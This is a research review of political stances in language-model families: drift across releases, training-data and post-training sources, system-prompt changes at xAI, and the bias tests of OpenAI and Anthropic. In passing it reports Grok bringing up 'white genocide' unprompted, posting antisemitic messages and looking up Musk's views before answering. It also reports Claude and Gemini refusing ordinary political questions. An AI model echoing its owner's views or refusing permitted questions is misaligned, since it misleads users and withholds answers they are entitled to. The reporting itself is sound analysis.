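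The two releases also answered different people. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed it twice, and then it mostly answered liberals, including 68% of moderate liberals. When pressed twice, Grok 4.3 answered 62% of moderate conservatives. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI, Grok's developer, intended the change, though it fits Elon Musk's public statements. The comparison covers only Grok, so it doesn't show whether other families moved in the same period.

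Later releases of Grok have been fairly consistent in direction. Grok 4.1, 4.3 and (with web search) 4.7 each came out to the right of the models tested beside them. The tests differed, so this agreement is some evidence of a stable position but not proof. Grok has been less consistent in how evenly it treats the two sides. Among the seven commercial models that Phan and colleagues tested, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best combined score for tone and helpfulness, and Grok 4.3 had the worst.

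For the other large American families, the change appears to be small. *Changing Tunes* (2026), by Nogueira and colleagues, followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, with 200 questions on 12 political topics. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. Some models and topics moved more than others, so the gaps between families probably changed a little. The models also hedged more over time. *“Turning right”?* (2025) ran the Political Compass more than 3,000 times and found that newer versions of ChatGPT had also moved to the right, while remaining left-libertarian. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) compared four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and the newer ones appeared less left-leaning.

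Hedging could account for part of this drift, as the Opus 5 episode suggests. Suppose 40% of a model's answers lean left, 10% lean right and the rest are neutral. If left counts as −1, neutral as 0 and right as +1, the average is −0.30. If the next version hedges more, so that only 20% of its answers lean left and 5% lean right, the average becomes −0.15. The model's score has moved to the right even though it gives fewer right-leaning answers. Researchers can avoid this confusion by reporting the left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral shares separately.

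Changes between early GPT versions were much larger. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) cites a finding that two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers to 27% of the OpinionQA questions, far more often than early GPT models changed their answers when researchers repeated a question. Neumann and colleagues also asked three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate how much harm various claims could do to particular groups. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the average rating of claims about illegal immigration rose by 1.82 points. But ratings of control statements such as "A circle is round" also changed by 0.55 points, so some of the rise may reflect a change in how the model used the scale.

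There is less evidence on moral values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values of successive GPT models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5, converged on an increasingly compact core. But GPT-2 is a base model from 2019, so part of this change may come from turning base models into assistants. Naser (2026), in *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations and their societal implications*, tracked moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan objects that this study and similar ones do not state how small a change they could have detected.

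Large changes between releases are also common outside politics. In *The Moving Target*, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on measures of trustworthiness. Adjacent generations differed by well over the amount expected from an unchanged model.

### Why long comparisons are hard

Timoneda could compare the two Grok releases only because the February conversations already existed. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can ask it new questions. Metaxa and Engler point out that no chatbot's past answers can be collected later, so researchers have to collect them before they know which ones will matter. Cen and colleagues spent about $33,000 collecting less than four months of data, even with free credits from two of the companies.

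Researchers who use the same model name twice may be testing different versions, because some names always refer to one dated version while others move to a newer one when the developer updates the service. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Testing a name that moves shows what customers currently get, and testing a dated version alongside it provides a useful control. If the results for both change on the same day, the researchers should first suspect their own equipment.

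Even an unchanged model can appear to drift. Kaplan ran the same Qwen model on two rented servers at different times, and it scored 2.8 percentage points lower on a test of self-interest in the later run. Almost all of the difference disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position. An opinion test that treats neutral answers as a middle score could show false drift in the same way.

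Most of these studies use one AI model to score another, and companies update and withdraw the grading models too. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases largely cancel out when the same grader scores the answers from before and after a change. But if a new grader labels fewer answers as left-leaning, every family will seem to move to the right at once. Researchers can prevent this by saving the full answers and having one grader score all of them again.

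A result of "no change" rules out only shifts large enough for the test to detect. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, Kaplan could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that started near the top of the scale, but in models whose answers varied more, the shift had to be 6 to 11 points. One comparison with a Llama model found no significant change, but the data were compatible with a fall of up to 8.6 points. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would help more than finding a better grader.

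### When a developer changes direction

A developer can also change a family's positions on purpose, by retraining the model or rewriting its system prompt. When that happens, the signature holds only for a particular period. For example, calling Grok the most conservative of the major families fits the tests of releases 4.1 to 4.7 fairly well, but American ratings from the summer of 2025 placed it furthest to the left.

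Dividing up the variance does not distinguish a change of direction from constant inconsistency, because it ignores the order of the versions. In this invented example, both families average zero and have the same variance between versions:

| Invented scores | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family C | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Family D | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |

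Family C has had two successive signatures, and predicting each version's positions from the previous version's would have been right two times out of three. Family D has never had a signature. Telling these cases apart requires at least two versions after a change, so a single new release with unusual positions is not yet evidence of a new signature.

A practical test is whether a new release is closer to its predecessor than to other companies' current models. Vasilyev made this comparison over 25 days, and researchers could repeat it at every release with the same questions. They would need to compare the models subject by subject, because a change of direction may affect only some of a family's habits. Google, for example, restricted what Gemini would answer about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and Metaxa and Engler note that it has more recently moved towards giving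 both sides. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still refused most of the Swiss Smartvote questions.

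## Where the positions come from in training

A new release can pick up or change its positions during either pre-training or post-training. If stances come from pre-training, families that learn from similar web text should end up with similar stances. If they come from post-training, each developer's example answers and ratings could give its family different stances. Good evidence supports both accounts, and much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured.

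### The politics of the training text

An early experiment, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), tested whether political text can shift a model's political positions. The researchers continued pre-training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and Reddit posts with the same three leanings. Left-leaning text generally moved a model's Political Compass score towards the left and the libertarian end, and right-leaning text moved it the other way. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

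Most of the shifts were much smaller. Training on news text changed RoBERTa's social score by only 0.64 points on average, on a scale from −10 to +10, and longer training on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes. Kamal and colleagues found that even politically neutral training text can move compass scores, so shifts this small are hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues also chose their text for its politics, which developers who collect billions of web pages do not normally do.

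In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied the training data of three open models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The datasets are public and do not overlap. The researchers took about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each, excluding code and mathematics collections. Two language models labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them broke ties. "Neutral" covered recipes and product pages as well as political texts that took no clear side.

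| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
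| Preference pairs | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Only about 5% of the pre-training documents took a political side, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contained less political text, and it was more one-sided.

The exact shares are uncertain. On news articles labelled by people, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. However, when 95% of documents are neutral, even occasional false positives can distort the totals. Ceron and colleagues therefore checked three pre-training datasets without the classifier, using the known political leanings of news outlets, and found the same imbalance in all three.

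### What a correlation of 0.88 means

A count of left-leaning documents doesn't show which policies they favour, so Ceron and colleagues also measured stances on eight broad issues, including welfare, migration, the environment, and law and order. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, which gave every dataset a score from −1 to +1:

stance in the data = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

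If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the score is +0.5.

Ceron and colleagues scored the models on the same scale, using their responses to 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Each model answered every statement 30 times under each of 72 combinations of wording and instructions. The researchers then calculated how closely a model's scores followed those of its training data across the eight issues.

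The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs. It was highest, at 0.96, for OLMo 3 after training on example answers. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, probably because Pythia gave so many unusable answers. Five of the seven pairs involve OLMo 3, so the average mainly describes that family.

This result is weaker evidence than it appears that training data shapes a model's positions, because the stances in the four pre-training datasets also correlate with one another, at 0.96 on average. A model's positions would therefore probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that they have shown only an association and that changing the data might not change the model in proportion.

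Correlation also does not measure whether a model's stances are as strong as those in its data. If each of the model's stances were half as strong, the correlation would still be 1. This matters for OLMo 3, where the base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished assistant but more weakly.

The similarity between the datasets plausibly explains the shared lean. Developers who filter the web in different ways still seem to end up with text that favours environmental protection and opposes strict migration policy. The similarity is a poor explanation for signatures, though, because training on nearly the same text is unlikely to make model families differ. The Pile and RefinedWeb did have significantly different scores from the OLMo 3 datasets on economic and foreign policy, but all the datasets still leaned the same way on both.

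### How post-training can teach a stance by accident

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, but a model can also pick up a stance from training material unrelated to those rules. Training on example answers makes every word of each example more probable, so the model learns what the developer wanted to teach, such as clear explanations, along with whatever else the examples have in common. If most of them accept the user's premise, the model learns to do so too, including when the user asks about immigration.

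Preference ratings, which reward one answer over another, can have the same effect. Suppose raters like thorough answers and ignore what those answers say about carbon taxes. If the more thorough answer supports a carbon tax in 60% of the pairs where the two answers disagree about it, training will still push the model towards support. Pairs in which both answers take the same side do little to change the model's stance.

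The side effects of fine-tuning can be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both copies' political answers differed considerably from the original model's, but usually in similar ways and without a clear lean to either side.

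### Stances during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured models' stances repeatedly during post-training to find out when those stances change. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At regular intervals, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to be supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 92%.

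They first trained each base model on one of two popular sets of example answers. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca consists of tasks and answers generated by a language model. The choice made a large difference. On immigration, the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat and was close to its peak after 9% of training. With Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

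These changes reflect the datasets. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat is neutral because GPT-3.5 wrote the dataset's answers. If so, distillation can pass on a model's neutrality as well as its writing style.

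The next stage used preference ratings from two standard datasets and three training methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage changes stances very little. That is fair for abortion, where no category of answer moved by more than 13 points in their summary, but harder to accept for climate change, where SimPO raised the supportive share by 27 points.

They suggest the changes are generally small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same side and differ in style. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made the supportive answer the preferred one throughout one version of the dataset and the rejected one throughout the other.

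When training favoured supportive answers on immigration, the smaller Llama model's supportive answers rose by 53 points under DPO and 15 under SimPO, but did not rise under PPO. When training favoured opposing answers, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO and DPO both include a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, and the strength of this term affected how far the stances moved. A developer who adjusts it to keep training stable may also affect how much the model's opinions can change.

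The experiments started from finished base models, so they cannot show how much pre-training contributed. The models were also small. But Bhatia and colleagues report that *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a 2026 analysis by Engels and others, found a similar pattern for safety behaviour in a commercial family.

### Base models compared with assistants

Another way to find out what post-training does is to compare a base model with the assistant made from it. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, did this for the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. They used 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, each in 30 versions, some of which reversed the statement's meaning. Their score runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right):

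support for a side = share of answers agreeing with its statements − share disagreeing

political bias = (support for the right − support for the left) / 2

A model that agrees with everything supports both sides equally and scores zero, so a tendency to agree does not look like a political lean.

In all three families, the base models scored close to zero and the assistants were clearly to the left of them. This fits OpinionQA's earlier finding that human feedback brought OpenAI's models closer to liberal respondents.

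A base model that scores near zero may still have a lean. One Llama base model looked moderately left-wing when prompted for its opinion and strongly right-wing when prompted to respond to the statement. An average over such results is a poor guide to what the model would write elsewhere. Rozado found a slight left lean in longer texts written by base models, so post-training may partly bring out a lean that was already there.

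Some of the leftward shift may also come from teaching models to be polite about social groups. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) asked people and eleven models to judge invented individuals who varied in religion, nationality, gender and other traits. In a German test that asked how socially close respondents could imagine being to each individual, people rated Muslims less favourably, while some models instead rated non-religious people below Muslims. Such socially desirable answers were especially common in post-trained models, though the base models gave many more unusable answers.

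Weeber and colleagues suggest that naming a marginalised group triggers behaviour the models learned in post-training. A political questionnaire could score this behaviour as culturally left-wing, even if the developer only wanted to prevent insults. Negative stereotypes still appeared in less direct tests, so the change in answers may be superficial.

### When post-training favours a country

Bladon and co-author Brinnae Bent make the strongest case that the positions come from post-training. They tested seven base models and the assistants made from them: Mistral from France, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 from the United States, and Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4 from China. The models read short accounts of conflicts between two countries and had to choose which country acted more justifiably. In one account, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the two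 governments disagree about whether the incursion was deliberate.

The design rules out several simple explanations for a preference. Each type of conflict had versions with each country as the aggressor, and each pair of countries appeared in both orders. The researchers also asked which country acted less justifiably, since a model that favours one side should switch its answer. They kept the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers switched most reliably and applied them to 28 pairs of countries.

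The results are in log-odds, which compare the probabilities of the two answers:

log-odds for China = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

Zero means no preference. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Negative scores of the same size mean the same odds in the opposite direction.

These are the English-language results for the four Chinese families, with shifts calculated before rounding:

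| Family | Base model | Assistant | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

Qwen's base model showed no significant preference for or against China, although Alibaba trained it mostly on Chinese-language text. The assistant favoured China by about 18 to 1, so post-training multiplied the odds by about 21. Its preference was as strong in routine disputes as in politically sensitive ones, such as those over sovereignty. It was much stronger in disputes with the United States (+4.34) than in those with Indonesia (+0.78).

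Memorized facts about China do not seem to explain Qwen's preference for it. When the researchers used invented countries, Qwen preferred the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" (+0.88) and scored the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest (−1.03). Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its preference for China from +3.09 to +1.37.

All three Western families shifted against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Qwen, GLM and Baichuan shifted towards it, so six of the seven families moved towards the side of the country or region that made them. But only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Western families that moved against China did not necessarily favour their own country. The assistant from the French company Mistral scored −1.46 for France in English and +0.45 in French.

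### How far the result reaches

Six of seven families shifting the same way is suggestive, but seven families are too few to establish a rule. If each family were equally likely to shift either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Qwen and Mistral had the largest shifts.

Two of the seven comparisons are also doubtful. GLM's supposed base model behaved unlike the other six and may already have been trained on instructions. Mistral's base model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its preference between them means little. Four of the other five families moved in the expected direction, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven 37.5% of the time.

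The models had only about 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently. The scenarios also left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese models differ most clearly from American ones.

The forced-choice format may exaggerate the preferences users see. When Qwen could write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its log-odds fell to +0.84, and its final choices were split almost evenly between China and the other country. Gemma's log-odds instead moved further from zero, from −1.01 to −4.65. Bladon and Bent point out that six of the seven assistants kept the same direction of preference in both formats, but the size of the preference depends on the format.

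Measuring a base model is again the hardest problem. Qwen's base model put nearly all its probability on the two answer letters, so it followed the format, but it may not have used the story to choose between them. Bladon and Bent average over different orders of the options, as do Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, whose base models looked evenly split on survey questions. The score of −0.15 could therefore come from a model with no preference or from one whose preference the test does not detect. Bladon and Bent accept that they cannot rule out hidden preferences. Measuring the base model's perplexity on texts sympathetic to each country would be a useful check.

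### Fitting the two accounts together

The two accounts are compatible if pre-training mostly sets the direction of a stance and post-training mostly sets its strength. Ceron and colleagues used a correlation, which can detect a matching pattern even when it is weak, and found that pattern already present in OLMo 3's base model. Faulborn and colleagues and Bladon and Bent measured how strongly models lean, and found most of the lean in the assistants. This explanation fits Qwen's stance on China less well, because the base model showed no preference for post-training to strengthen.

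Where a position comes from probably depends on the subject. On welfare or the environment, web text seems to lean the same way in every large dataset, so the models start from a similar position. On China, developers' countries take opposing sides, and the example answers and ratings developers use in post-training may reflect that. Pre-training therefore better explains much of the lean that model families share, while post-training better explains the differences that distinguish them.

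A study of OLMo 3 at each stage of training adds a reason to expect some positions to be harder to change than others. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked for arbitrary choices, such as a random butterfly, and checked whether a model kept its favourite answer when they put the question in an everyday setting. The base model had a favourite and kept it on 9.8% of questions, and the final model did so on 12.6%. The share of questions on which the model had a favourite but dropped it rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

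If political stances behave similarly, those that stay the same when a question is reworded should mostly come from pre-training, and post-training should add many that depend on the prompt. This fits the earlier finding that positions shared by all families tend to be the most stable. But choosing a butterfly is very different from choosing a migration policy, and developers have little reason to train a model's preferences about butterflies.

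Post-training also seems to have most influence on the subjects its data cover. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares base models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families after the same post-training. On questions the training covered, their party preferences were almost equally strong, at 35.5, 35.4 and 35.6. On questions it did not cover, the figures for Llama and Qwen were only about 19. So the same training data can make models from different families about equally partisan, at least on the subjects the data cover.

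### The experiment that would decide between them

Bladon and Bent propose testing models at every stage of post-training, as researchers can with OLMo. This would show when a stance appears, but not always why. For example, OLMo 3's pre-training and post-training data both lean left, so comparing its stages can't fully separate the effects of the two.

A better experiment would swap the post-training data between two families. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used this design, called cross-tuning, to study cognitive biases such as the framing effect. The researchers trained two base models, OLMo and T5, on their own and each other's instruction data, and repeated the training with different random seeds. Across 32 biases, models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data.

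For political stances, the results might look like these invented scores, from −1 (against a policy) to +1 (for it):

| | Post-training data from family A | Post-training data from family B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model from family A | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Base model from family B | +0.4 | −0.3 |

Changing the base model moves the score by 0.2, and changing the post-training data moves it by 0.7, so post-training would explain most of the difference between these two families. If the numbers were reversed, pre-training would explain most of it. The result could also be mixed, with the same post-training examples moving one base model's score a lot and the other's very little.

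Itzhak and colleagues found that pre-training matters more than post-training for cognitive biases such as the framing effect, but that may not hold for political positions. General instruction data rarely includes examples meant to teach a model to avoid the framing effect, whereas post-training data often includes political questions. The results for party preferences suggest that post-training could therefore matter more for politics.

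The most informative version would use Qwen and a Western family, ask about both China and ordinary domestic policy, and score written answers as well as forced choices. It would need the developers' cooperation, since outsiders don't have most companies' post-training data. Even then, the base models would differ in size and design as well as in their pre-training text. To isolate the effect of the text, someone would have to pre-train the same model on two different collections, which Itzhak and colleagues consider too costly to be realistic.

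### Differences without different data

Two models can differ even if they learn from identical text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. They trained a classifier to tell which of three models had written a passage, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

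| What differed between the three models | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Size, from 0.5 to 3 billion parameters | 55.6% |
| Learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) | 49.4% |
| Random seed (the starting values and the order of the text) | 46.1% |
| Weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) | 43.0% |
| Starting values only | 39.9% |

The models remained distinguishable when only the random numbers at the start of training differed. The order of the post-training examples had a similar effect. When three copies of one model trained on the same Alpaca examples in different orders, the classifier identified the correct copy 40.3% of the time.

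These accidental differences are much weaker than those between real families. When the same kind of classifier had to identify which of six public base models had written a passage, it was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Models that differed only in their starting values or the order of their training text became harder to tell apart as training continued, and they differed mostly in how often they used particular words. Suzuki and colleagues did not measure opinions, so their results don't show that a random seed can change a model's position on abortion.

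Training several copies of a model with different seeds would give a stricter baseline than sampling one unchanged model twice. A gap between families would point to the data or to a developer's decisions only if it were much larger than the gaps between those copies. Itzhak and colleagues ran this kind of check for cognitive biases and found that the seed had a small effect, slightly larger than its effect on factual knowledge.

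Another way to test whether a difference is accidental is to check whether it recurs in later versions. A developer who trains the next version from scratch normally starts with new random numbers, so a purely accidental difference should not keep returning, though it could persist if the developer builds the new version on the old base model. A difference that comes from the data can recur without anyone having chosen it. For example, a developer who reuses examples like Alpaca's in every version may keep producing models that sound supportive of immigration, even if nobody at the company ever discussed the subject.

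## What developers instruct and what they disclose

A chatbot's positions can also change without any training. Whoever operates the service decides what text reaches the model along with the user's question, and what happens to the answer before the user sees it. A message may go through four controls:

1. A classifier, often a small separate model, checks the message and may block it.
2. The operator's software adds the system prompt, which becomes part of the text from which the model predicts every token of its answer.
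3. If the product searches the web, the software adds passages from the pages it finds. The operator can exclude some outlets or favour others.
4. A filter checks the answer and may delete or replace it.

A refusal can come from any of these controls or from post-training, and users usually can't tell which. Brookings researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered political quiz questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often. The researchers could only suggest that Anthropic had added safeguards.

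Choosing a chatbot's sources does not guarantee control over its positions. Truth Social's chatbot scored left of centre despite its conservative sources, perhaps because many of the articles it cited had little to do with the question.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok is the best-documented case because its users could read many of its instructions. In February 2025, they found an instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for approval. The company quickly removed the line.

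On 14 May, someone changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X, and the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), xAI called the change unauthorised but did not name the person responsible. It promised stricter reviews and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* lists xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major companies that made their system prompts public.

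In early July, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Grok also posted antisemitic messages that month, and PolitiFact links such incidents to Grok's training material and instructions.

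It is less clear how much the new instructions contributed to Grok's move to the right. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI risks to the public, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the instructions caused it. Brookings considers further training a more likely cause, citing a New York Times test in which the July version answered more than half of a set of political questions further to the right than the May version had. Comparing the two versions can't settle this if both the model and its prompt changed. Researchers would have to run the same version with the old instructions and again with the new ones.

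The published prompts may also have been incomplete. According to a retrospective, a prompt line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" caused the antisemitic posts. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, could not find that line in the history of xAI's published prompts, so either xAI had not published all of Grok's instructions or the retrospective was wrong.

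Days later, the newly released Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. According to The New Republic (2026), this became known from the model's reasoning logs, one of which mentioned looking for Musk's views on immigration. Such a habit may not appear in a published system prompt, because a model can also learn it in training.

### The claims for Grok 4.20

By 2026, xAI was advertising Grok's positions. In March, a spokesperson called Grok 4.20 the "only non-woke AI in existence" and said that its answers were based on evidence. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, describes screenshots that Musk and other users posted in support of this claim:

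| Question | Grok | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is America on stolen land? | No | Yes | Yes | Complex |
| Is Donald Trump racist? | No | No direct answer | No direct answer | No direct answer |
| Was Trump right to authorise the strike on Iran? | Yes | No | No direct answer | No direct answer |

These answers are weak evidence of neutrality. Whether the strike was right is partly a moral question, so "yes" is as much a stance as "no". Users also chose which screenshots to post, and a single answer doesn't show what a model usually says. Grok 4.20 voted against nearly all the Swiss referendum proposals, so a preference for the word "no" could explain two of Grok's three answers, though not the one on Iran. The examples do fit xAI's claim that Grok is more willing to answer directly.

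### Four kinds of disclosure

xAI's description of Grok as truth-seeking and its published prompt disclose different things. A developer can disclose an aim, an instruction, the training data or a measured result, and each leaves something out.

| Disclosure | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | Whether the model follows them |
| Instruction | Grok's system prompt | What the model would answer without it |
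| Training data | The public datasets used for OLMo 3 | Which documents produced a given stance |
| Measured result | Anthropic's even-handedness scores | How the model behaves outside the test |

A developer that is open in one way may not be open in others. DeepSeek, for example, lets anyone download its models, so researchers can test them without the filters in its app. But it does not publish the training data, which researchers would need to trace a model's position on Taiwan to its source.

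Developers mostly disclose aims. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). One of its principles is that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. In an earlier revision, OpenAI also embraced intellectual freedom (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). In October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

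Anthropic publishes a constitution, which describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. It says it wants Claude to treat competing political views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", as quoted in a Fortune (2025) article on its bias test. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports that, in training, the company rewards Claude for answers that match a list of traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify Claude as conservative or liberal. This disclosure covers what the training rewards, but not which example answers received high scores.

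### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias. OpenAI describes its own in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), and Harvey describes Anthropic's in *Can AI Describe Your Politics Better Than You Can?* (2025).

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 questions: 100 topics, each with five political slants | 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics |
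| Models | Four, all from OpenAI | Six, from five companies |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 as a check on 250 prompts |
| Main result | Bias about 30% lower in GPT-5 than in earlier models | 94–95% even-handed for two Claude models |
| Not covered | Answers that use web search | Which side a model takes when nobody asks it to argue for one |

OpenAI's grader checks for five problems: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. It gives an overall score from 0 (no bias) to 1. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, scored above zero.

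The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Charged liberal questions affected them more than charged conservative ones. This fits Timoneda's finding that most systems adapt more readily to liberal users.

OpenAI's score measures how much bias an answer contains, but not its direction. Two models could have the same score even if one always favoured the left and the other the right. The score is therefore of little use for identifying a signature, though it can show whether a new version has become more biased.

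OpenAI's most quoted figure is that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in actual use show signs of political bias. OpenAI attributes this low rate partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions, but the page reporting it does not give a separate rate for political conversations. If 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased without exceeding OpenAI's figure, and if only 0.1% did, up to 10% could be.

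Anthropic's test gives a model two opposing requests, such as one to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and another to argue that it weakens healthcare. The grader checks whether both answers are equally detailed and engaged. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test also measures how often a model acknowledges the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate at 46%, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

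A model could score high for even-handedness and still have a lean, because it could argue equally well for both sides on request but support one of them whenever a user asked a neutral question. The Claude models' low refusal rate of 3–5% is also specific to this kind of request. Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused the quizzes in the Brookings test, which asked for its own preferences.

Claude graded its own answers as well as its rivals', so it matters whether GPT-5 graded them similarly. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between the two graders' ratings of 0.86 for even-handedness, 0.76 for opposing views and 0.82 for refusals. The graders agreed fairly well, but a correlation would not show whether one was consistently more lenient. They differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in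 Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers in which one only acknowledged that the subject was complex, while Claude rated such pairs as uneven. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on the grader's standard for equal treatment.

Brookings criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests as opaque and calls for a shared standard that outsiders can check. The complaint about opacity fits OpenAI better, because it published only sample questions and simplified grading instructions. Anthropic released all its prompts and its grading instructions, which lets others repeat its test on new models. When Phan and colleagues did so, Grok 4.3 scored far below Grok 4's 96%, so a good score is weak evidence about later versions.

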